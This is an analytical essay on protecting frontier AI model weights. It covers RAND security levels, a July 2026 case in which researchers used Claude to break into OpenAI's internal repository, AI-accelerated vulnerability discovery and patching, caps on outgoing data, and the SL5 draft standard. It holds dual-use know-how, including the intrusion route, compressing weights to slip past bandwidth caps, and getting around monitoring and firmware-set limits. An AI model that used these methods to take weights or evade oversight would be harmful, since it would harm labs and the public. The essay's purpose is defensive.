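This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron used Claude to reach the company's private code in under 72 hours. The three researchers, who published under their online names, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to get into the company's main internal code repository. They submitted one harmless proposed change to prove they had access, then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their initial report and later paid them $6,500.

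The researchers did not reach any model weights. The repository holds none, according to 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a Chinese business news report that cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's review found that the researchers had read only a limited amount of code and information about the repository. The code is still valuable. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers stopped voluntarily, so it is unknown how much further they would have got, and the case does not show that the weights were safe.

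The $6,500 reward is a poor measure of what the access was worth. OpenAI said that it paid only for the weakness on its own side, and that its bug bounty had explicitly excluded the company's user forum, through which the researchers had entered.

The intrusion's headcount falls between OC2 (one professional) and OC3 (ten). 第一财经 mentions only the researchers' own subscriptions to AI services, which suggests a small budget. The 72 hours understate the effort because rootxharsh and colleagues had started studying frontier AI companies a few months earlier. They are also specialists, and they began with a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security researchers. The case therefore supports the claim that a small expert team can get far into an AI developer's systems, but not that an amateur can.

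It is less clear whether cheap exploits were the reason. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that people chose the target and found the way in, and that a weakness in OpenAI's login system exposed the code. He also points out that a fix for the flaw in the forum's software already existed but had not been installed on the forum. RAND would not have expected only states or syndicates to exploit such a flaw, since it gave OC2 attackers a score of 4 for flaws the victim has failed to patch and 2 for flaws without a full patch.

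Trent is right that this did not test what a zero-day costs. But the researchers needed the exploit, and a better model helped them get it. Their first attempts against OpenAI's forum failed, and they succeeded only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 partway through their work. The exploit then let them take advantage of OpenAI's mistake in the login system. Most large companies have similar mistakes somewhere behind their outer defences, and cheaper exploits let more people get close enough to use them.

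### Two ways to repair a tiered plan

Planners who want to keep RAND's classes can re-score the attack vectors regularly. RAND allows for this, saying that its scores estimate current feasibility and that its benchmarks will probably need corrections. For each vector, testers would determine what an attacker with the people, time and money of a given class can do with the latest models, then update the scores and apply the placement rule again.

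Some of the necessary testing already happens. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the company continuously uses its models to search for ways into its own systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security exercise in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. These tests help OpenAI find holes in its defences, but they do not measure how likely a syndicate with $1 million is to succeed, and when a test finds nothing, the testers may have missed something.

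The main weakness of re-scoring is that it is slow. RAND's report came out 14 months after its experts on AI know-how met in May 2025. In Xint's test, the cost of finding one Chrome flaw fell about tenfold in two months, and the success of an attack at OpenAI apparently depended on a model released partway through it. Testing is faster than interviewing experts, but it takes skilled staff away from other work. 第一财经 reports that OpenAI at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defence. Some protections, such as special hardware and secure buildings, also take too long to put in place for a company to redesign them after every new score.

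Re-scoring would also not fix the placement rule's blind spot. RAND could do that by adding a second cut-off. For instance, if a class scored 4 or more on zero-days at scale, the matching level would have to include the extra layers that RAND now reserves for SL4. A rise in OC3's score from 2 to 4 would then change what SL3 requires.

The alternative is to define attackers by what they can do instead of what they spend. A company might promise to stop an outsider who has 50 working zero-days for products it uses, can sustain an intrusion for three months and has no inside help. This definition stays the same whether an exploit costs $500,000 or $5,000. It also lets planners set exploits, labour and access separately, so it describes attackers with uneven capabilities, such as spyware companies, better than a single scale does. A company could test its promise by hiring a team of hackers,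 giving them the same exploits, time and access, and seeing whether they reach the weights.

However, a definition by ability does not show how many attackers fit it or how often they will try. Suppose a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt by the outsider just described. If only a few states have that ability and the company faces five attempts a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 23 percent. If criminals acquire the same ability and the company faces 100 attempts a year, the chance is more than 99 percent. The company meets the same standard in both cases, so to notice the difference, planners would have to estimate who can afford the exploits, which depends on their price.

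Abilities are also harder to observe than budgets, particularly the ability that matters most here, having zero-days at scale. RAND's experts disagreed especially strongly about it, and a group that has many zero-days will try to keep that secret.

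## Whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers use them

AI models that find flaws cheaply for attackers can do the same for the people who maintain the software. The hopeful argument is that if a program has a limited number of flaws and its maker searches it first, the maker can fix them before attackers find them. The maker also has an advantage because it only has to correct the mistake, while an attacker has to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, which is still much harder than finding it. One patch then protects every customer who installs it.

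AI labs also have the advantage of using their strongest models before anyone else. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) described critical flaws that an unreleased internal model had found in widely used browsers and operating systems. A lab can use such a model to search its own systems for flaws while outsiders still have weaker models.

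Some early results support the argument. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Project Glasswing, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) concluded that giving defenders better models was more likely to help them than to help attackers.

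After someone finds a flaw, defenders still have to confirm it, write a patch and install the patch on every affected machine. An attacker needs only one useful flaw that defenders have not yet patched everywhere.

### More flaws found, more flaws exploited

Most public counts use CVE numbers, the identifiers that authorised organisations give to publicly disclosed flaws. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the morning of November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

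Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws from January to August. The figures below are from the study as reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a comparison by Talos, Cisco's security research unit, based on the US government's list of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks.

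| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | 113% |
| Google | Exploited flaws | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in the first eight months of 2026 | 67% at a yearly rate |
| CVE.ICU (2025), VulnCheck (2026) | New CVE numbers | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 100,222 by November 13, 2026 | 108% |
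| VulnCheck | Flaws with first evidence of exploitation | About 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half of 2026 | 10% |
| Talos | New CVE numbers | – | – | 105% in a year |
| Talos | Additions to the US government's list | – | – | 37% in a year |

The counts of exploited flaws differ because they use different definitions. Google's figure seems to cover only flaws that became public and were exploited in the same period. VulnCheck counts every flaw whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in that half-year, even if it had been public for years. All three counts rose, but more slowly than the number of published flaws.

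VulnCheck also divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number of newly published ones. The result was 1.4 percent for the first half of 2026, and KIberblick described it as stable in November. If the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws grows with the number published. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222, so defenders would face about twice as many exploited flaws.

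The share of published flaws that are exploited has fallen over a longer period. Garrity puts it at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023, almost twice the latest figure. But when the number of published flaws doubles, the share has to halve to keep the number of exploited flaws constant. In Talos's figures, the number of published flaws grew by a factor of 2.05 and additions to the exploited list grew by a factor of 1.37, so the ratio of additions to published flaws fell by only a third.

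The ratio is also a doubtful measure. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, advises against dividing one by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws without any change in the software.

Many exploited flaws matter little to an AI lab. A third of those VulnCheck counted were in content management systems, the programs used to run ordinary websites. Network and security equipment, which does stand between outsiders and model weights, accounted for 14 percent of the flaws Google counted, or about 20 in eight months.

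The growth in published flaws is partly good news, since makers often publish a flaw together with its patch. Before June 2026, Microsoft's monthly releases covered about 100 flaws on average. The October release covered 1,415, and Talos knew of only one that attackers had already exploited. Microsoft therefore seems to have fixed more than 1,400 flaws before any attacker used them, which is the best evidence that defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers use them. But nobody can be sure, because all these counts of exploited flaws include only detected attacks, so they miss a spy agency that uses an exploit quietly.

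Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general. The same problem makes this figure less reassuring, because it covers only disclosed flaws, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret.

### The queue after discovery

Anthropic (2026) keeps the most detailed public record of what happens to flaws after they are discovered, a dashboard that tracks those its models have found in other people's open-source software. A ledger on the dashboard lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

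| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

Maintainers have released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12 percent, which is probably the fairest figure. It may be a little low, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of those may be false alarms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has reported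 to them. The 217 are also only part of the 629 patched flaws, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

Maintainers are fixing more flaws than before, but the number of unpatched flaws is still growing. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these flaws had been reported only days earlier, so part of the backlog reflects the time that any repair takes.

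Anthropic's capacity to review findings is another limit. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. The new service sends findings directly to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

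Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much better experience. It encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single release. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can test and ship a patch quickly. An AI lab depends on software from both kinds of project, and a thief can search for flaws in the kind with the longer backlog of fixes.

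The ledger understates Glasswing's benefits because it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Still, almost seven months after Anthropic launched the programme, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to them, which is a poor sign for anyone relying on the labs' head start. If attackers get comparable models before maintainers patch the rest, finding those flaws first will have achieved little.

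The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings duplicated the company's own, so the rise is weak evidence of rediscovery.

### From disclosure to attack

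Once a flaw is published, defenders need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication has hardly changed, though. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Attackers may not have had the time or the need to exploit more flaws. For 23 percent of the newly exploited flaws, the evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier, down from 29 percent in 2025. Quick patching could not have prevented the first attacks on those flaws.

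Attackers exploit some flaws much faster than the median. In early 2026 an AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, whose products control remote access to corporate systems. Google's researchers saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. A company that took two weeks to install the patch would have been exposed to all six for at least a week. Hacktron was on the defenders' side, but its discovery helped only customers who installed the patch quickly.

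*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports an even shorter interval. Attacks on five flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for managing patient records, began within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their CVE numbers on November 8. VulnCheck saw the attacks on decoy computers running OpenEMR, which it had set up to attract attackers.

Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may no longer work reliably either. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays an August account from an open-source developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved. He could have exploited it well before the public patch. This is one developer's account of one flaw, but maintainers routinely discuss flaws with each other while preparing a fix. If a rough idea is enough to find a flaw, each person they consult adds to the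 risk.

Anthropic has responded by giving software makers less time to fix flaws. From January 1, 2027, it will normally disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the old period assumed that work happened at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw, but neither is still true. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

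A shorter deadline pressures slow makers, but some flaws could then become public before a patch exists. Anthropic is already holding back serious reports that are more than 90 days old, and it is giving the software's maintainers another 30 days. It will also agree on longer periods for flaws that makers cannot fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share.

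### What an AI lab can repair itself

An AI lab has the most control over software it wrote, such as its access control system and the programs that run its models. It has the source code, and its engineers can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix without asking anyone, though they still have to test the change.

The lab can also fix its own copy of open-source software before the maintainers publish a patch. This is an advantage for Anthropic, which scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that it says support "much of our own infrastructure". But the lab has to maintain each private fix until the official one arrives, and it cannot do this for every program it uses.

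The lab usually cannot correct the code in commercial firewalls, operating systems and virtual-machine software, so it has to wait for the maker to fix a flaw. It can report the flaw, switch off the affected feature or put another barrier in front of it. When the flaw is in a cloud service, the lab has nothing to install, but it cannot make the provider fix the flaw faster.

Firmware, the software built into chips, network cards and other devices, takes longer to fix. The manufacturer has to test an update for each type of device, and the lab often has to take machines out of use to install it. This is expensive when thousands of chips are training a model or serving customers around the clock. A flaw in the physical design of a chip can be even harder to fix. The manufacturer may offer a partial workaround that slows the chip down, and a full repair may require new hardware.

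The labs have published little about repairs to their own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the largest figure, but not how serious the issues were, how many remain or how many AI found. The figure is nearly 30 times the 629 patches in Anthropic's open-source programme. The two are not directly comparable, because an internal "issue" may be as small as a wrong setting, but the difference fits the idea that repair goes faster when whoever finds a flaw controls the system. OpenAI continuously searches its own systems for flaws but has not published how many it has found or fixed this way.

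Defenders can be slow to install fixes even when they have strong models for finding flaws. OpenAI had access to some of the world's best, but Hacktron's researchers still got in through a forum on which nobody had installed an available fix.

Installing every patch immediately can cause outages. In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its own outage around the same time. An AI lab with paying customers must likewise choose between testing a patch for another week and installing it today. It could reasonably accept more outages from quick patching on the machines that hold its weights than on the rest of its network.

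Anthropic is also taking on more of the slow repairs itself. It is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical machines, so in October it added goals for the physical security of its data centres and for platform security. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements, including these, by July 1, 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its AI could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on these dates its most valuable model yet could arrive months before the security work is finished.

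### Safer software later, valuable weights now

In the long run, defenders may well fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Anthropic also argues that language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale. This technique uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires, and it can rule out whole types of flaws in advance. It does not help if the specification is wrong or if an employee gives away a password. Software makers also keep writing new code, and they would have to check it before release to keep their lead.

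A lab guarding model weights has to prevent theft while software makers are still working through their backlog of flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a theft is 2 percent a month for the 18 months this takes and 0.1 percent a month for the ten years after that. The chance of at least one theft is then about 30 percent in the first 18 months and about 11 percent in the following decade. In this example, most of the risk falls in the first period, even though the second is more than six times as long.

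Most companies can recover from a bad transition. A hospital that loses its patient system to an attack can restore it and later benefit from better software, although it cannot make leaked records private again. A lab cannot undo the theft of its model weights either. If someone copies them in 2027, patches in 2029 will protect the lab's newer models but will not retrieve the copy.

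## Protections that do not depend on exploits being expensive

While software makers work through their backlog of flaws, an AI lab has to assume that some attackers hold working exploits against products it uses. The lab can make attacks more expensive, for example by patching quickly so that attackers have to keep finding new flaws, but cheap exploits undo much of that benefit. It can also limit how much an attacker can take. Cheap exploits hardly weaken this protection, because even a thief with a free exploit for every program in the company would leave with very little.

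In the office building with electronic locks, better locks make the burglar's cards more expensive. If the ledgers can leave the basement only through a slot that passes one page an hour, even a burglar who can open every door still needs years to remove them all.

### RAND's measures if exploits were free

RAND's lists of measures for SL3 to SL5 include both protections that depend on exploits being expensive and protections that do not, though RAND did not divide them this way. The table is based on a hypothetical thief who has a free, working exploit for every existing flaw.

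| Measure | Where RAND introduces it | Effect on this thief |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patches within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems | SL3 | None, if the maker does not know of the flaw |
| Small attack surface | SL3, much stricter at SL4 | Works wherever the remaining code has no flaws |
| Independent security layers | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 | The thief needs more exploits, which cost nothing |
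| Narrow software interfaces to the weights | SL3 | Stops misuse of an account, but an exploit may get around it |
| Hardware limit on output rate | SL4 | Still limits how much can leave |
| Complete isolation from outside networks | SL5 | Still blocks direct attacks over the internet |

RAND counts a security layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Extra layers remain useful when exploits are cheap, because each break-in gives defenders another chance to detect the attacker. But eight layers of software provide much less protection if one AI model can find flaws in all of them.

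It is harder to say whether a small attack surface protects weights only while exploits are expensive. More searching usually turns up another flaw in a large program, but a very short program may have none left, and then no amount of money will buy an exploit for it. At SL4, RAND wants the security-critical parts to be small enough for people to check all of them, often by hand. At SL5, it adds formal verification of the most important hardware.

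Narrow interfaces mainly limit insiders and anyone using an insider's account. At SL3, even authorised researchers don't read the weights directly. They might send text to the model and get text back, or work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would let 50 people work on such a network and 20 copy the weights. At SL4, it recommends building the interfaces from simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, which gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit them.

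### A cap on outgoing data

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre protects weights because they are much larger than almost anything else that has to leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to Greenblatt, who proposed it in 2024. A lab estimates how much output its users need, then connects the machines that hold the weights to the outside through hardware that cannot carry much more than that. A thief who has taken over those machines still has to send the weights through that connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker "cannot steal more than 10 GB of anything", however they got in.

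The minimum number of days needed to steal the weights is the file size divided by the daily transfer limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights fill 2,000 GB and the connection passes 10 GB a day. A thief who uses the whole connection needs 200 days. If the lab has a 2 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that it misses the theft for all 200 days is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. A real thief would need longer, because using the whole connection would stop answers from reaching customers, who would complain.

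The price of exploits does not affect the 200 days needed to copy the weights, but it may affect the daily chance of noticing the theft, because monitoring tools are also software and an attacker with many zero-days can get past them. RAND therefore recommends that, at SL4, logs pass through one-way hardware to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them. A very long delay helps even if nobody notices the theft, because newer models may have overtaken the stolen one by the time the copy is complete.

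RAND suggests much tighter limits than the one in the example, which would let out data equal to almost twice the size of the weights every year. One of its options at SL3 is to let researchers run their own code on the weights as long as the total output stays under about 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware has to keep the combined output of all continuous connections below about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so copying all the weights through them would take about 20 years.

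The limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND mentions a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher and a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of a one-terabyte model and far more than the 1 percent RAND recommends.

RAND's SL5 limit on data leaving an isolated network is a fixed 50 GB a month. For a 2,000 GB model, this allows 30 percent of the weights to leave each year, six times the SL4 figure. But SL5 has stricter approval rules, because several people must review and approve everything that leaves.

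*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. It recommends such limits as a complement to checking the model's outputs, and also suggests blocking any outgoing message that does not answer an incoming request. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

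### How far a stolen copy can shrink

A thief can compress a model's weights before copying them out. Developers often compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed models to work quickly. A thief can accept a much smaller copy that is unusable until someone spends time and computing power restoring it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that this approach allows more than 16-fold compression with little loss of quality. They estimate that it could shorten a theft from months to days.

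The table applies this to the invented example. The last column uses the top of the range that Brown and colleagues think attackers could reach.

| | Full size | 16-fold compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to copy | 2,000 GB | 125 GB | 20 GB |
| Time at 10 GB a day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| Chance that the lab notices nothing | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Daily limit that would restore the 200 days | 10 GB | 625 MB | 100 MB |

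RAND's limit of 5 percent of the weights a year holds up better. At that rate, stealing a full copy would take 20 years without compression, 15 months with 16-fold compression, and about ten weeks with 100-fold compression. RAND partly allowed for compression in 2024, when it advised developers to assume that the weights were effectively at least ten times smaller than they looked.

Compression also weakens one of RAND's rules for SL5. The rule lets data leave the isolated network only on devices that hold at most 1 percent of the weights, so a thief would need at least 100 devices to take a full copy, but only seven if the weights were first compressed 16-fold.

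The experiments are less alarming than the headline figure. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, to 1.15 bits per weight. That is about 14-fold compression if each weight originally took 16 bits. After restoration, the model scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, only slightly below its original 56.5 percent. When they compressed a model with 7 billion weights roughly 11-fold, its score fell much more, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although they also spent much less on restoring it.

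The evidence for larger models is indirect. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 70 billion weights by a factor of 160. The result stayed numerically close to the original, but they did not test whether it still worked. They think larger models may be easier to compress. If so, the risk is greatest for frontier models, but nobody has published a test on one. The estimate that compression would cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days is also rough, because it assumes 32-fold compression and a constant 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, however much data the thief sends.

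Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves. In one, they trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. In another, they regularly rearranged the weights so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, but this failed because an attacker could undo the rearrangement.

Brown and colleagues favour the third defence, a forensic watermark. This is a hidden signature in the weights that records where and when the lab made a particular copy. It takes a fraction of a second to add and survived further training, but they did not test it against attempts to remove it. A watermark can help a lab find the leak and take the thief to court, but it does not stop the theft, and it is of little use against an intelligence service that never lets anyone else see its copy. Brown and colleagues also call strict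 limits on outgoing data one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and their compression results are a reason to set those limits lower.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, has made the most detailed public attempt to combine these protections. In March 2026 it published a preliminary version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

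The draft keeps RAND's OC5 attacker, which has a budget of up to $1 billion. Cheaper exploits hardly change what this attacker can do. A design that stops it should also stop a criminal syndicate that acquires a state's stock of exploits.

Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. They expect the value of such a lab's best model to come increasingly from internal research and less from selling access. The lab would therefore train and use the model on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network could span several buildings joined by encrypted lines.

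Within the network, the machines that read the weights sit in *weight enclaves*. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that the model designs run in a confined environment outside the enclave.

If every other protection fails, hardware still limits the data leaving each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the limit. They suggest ways to work within a low limit, such as sending out only the model's answer without its intermediate reasoning. The strongest model could also send out a short plan for weaker models to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sketches a similar arrangement, in which the strongest model gives very short answers to a weaker model's questions and the weaker model writes the text.

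The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Better compression makes this assumption less safe, as would a small model with dangerous abilities. If the assumption does not hold, the draft calls for other controls.

The draft also says that AI chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls their host computer. Its building requirements follow American government standards for rooms that hold highly classified material, including shielding against radio signals that might reveal data. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times and escort everyone else.

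The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It lists three main open questions. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data or other files that an adversary has designed to corrupt a model. Encrypted lines between distant sites may not be safe from the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

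### What these protections rest on

Exploit prices still affect these protections somewhat, because most of them contain software. The cap on outgoing data is least affected if it is a physical property of the connection. RAND suggests low-bandwidth cables, whose maximum speed an exploit cannot raise. If the cap is only a setting in a network device, an intruder might be able to change it through a flaw in the device's firmware.

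AI chips depend on firmware much more. According to Thiergart and colleagues, firmware runs all the chip's other protections, so an attacker who can modify it can switch them off. The draft would have chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. This keeps out firmware from anyone else but does not remove flaws in the manufacturer's own code, which AI may also make cheaper to find.

The chips on sale in March did not meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial chips were not designed to withstand physical attacks. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that *confidential computing*, which keeps data protected inside the chip while it is in use, was an important next step. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues later ranked it fourth among all priorities in AI security.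 Both groups recommended that companies develop and adopt it, but their recommendations are not evidence that current versions can withstand attacks by a state.

Attackers can reach even an air-gapped network. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used at least four zero-days. RAND cites a report that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant and attacked five suppliers beforehand. Free exploits would have saved them part of the expense, but they would still have needed the mechanic's access to the plant.

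Once a lab has closed off its network, people may become the easiest way in. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has five levels of vetting, with closer monitoring and stricter rules for staff with more access. But privacy laws in places like California and Illinois may limit how far a company can monitor its employees, and the draft leaves open how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard. Requiring two people for every sensitive operation also helps, because a spy then has to recruit or deceive both.

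Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between buildings. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published several results found by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

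That week US officials also urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries are still a reason for AI labs to replace older encryption soon, especially on lines between sites, where a spy could record the encrypted weights now and decrypt them later. The draft's two encryption devices from different suppliers would not help if both used the same weak method. The findings don't affect a slow cable or an air gap, because neither relies on encryption.

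### What strong protection costs

Researchers would be the first to notice the drawbacks of these protections. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, which even its SL3 interfaces do not allow. Inside one of the draft's enclaves, a researcher could not run changed code immediately, because somebody would have to test and sign it first. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

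A cap also limits how many customers a lab can serve. In a rough model of a GPT-4-sized system, Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That is about 3 terabytes a day, almost as much as the 3.6 terabytes of weights. RAND's limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year would allow 180 gigabytes, enough for only about 16,000 such users.

Even compressing the text tenfold would leave the service about 600 times over the limit. The lab could divide its customers among thousands of protected machines, each with its own limit, but it would then have to guard thousands of copies of the weights. Images and speech make the problem worse. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, one image a day multiplies each user's data by about 50, and adding half an hour of speech multiplies it by about 1,000. They suggest generating images and speech on separate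 machines, so that only the language model's text has to leave the most protected ones.

These figures suggest that RAND's sceptical experts were right about popular chatbots, while its enthusiasts were right about models for internal use. A few thousand researchers need far less output than 100 million customers, so a lab can set a very low output limit for an unreleased model. The Task Force's draft goes further and would put models on a network with no outside connection, so a lab could not sell online access to them.

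For models that customers use, RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked developing such a device eighth in importance.

The draft would also make it harder to train a model across several sites. It requires each enclave to stay in one facility and bars direct network connections between enclaves. Somebody has to carry any transfer above the limit on an encrypted storage device. Developers who train one model at several sites usually exchange large updates between them, so Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be impossible under this rule. They speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day.

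The buildings are slow to construct, and Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo also led RAND's 2024 study, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of that study's top security level. New security features in chips take years to develop, and labs have to request them before the manufacturer settles the design.

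### Whether to pay now or wait

Some of RAND's experts believed that the SL3 measures already stopped every attacker, which would make most of this spending unnecessary. That view is harder to defend now that exploits are cheaper, because many of the SL3 measures work by making attacks expensive. The argument that a company should not pay alone is more convincing. Nevo thinks a lab that invests heavily in security while its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage, and that companies would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

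Nevo therefore wants the US government to pay for research, build small prototypes and later own the full-scale facilities, with private partners helping to run them. Gekker and colleagues also recommend public investment in protections that a single company cannot justify commercially. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington has to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

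Waiting also carries risk. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the current path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Anthropic considers such automation plausible in early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target date.

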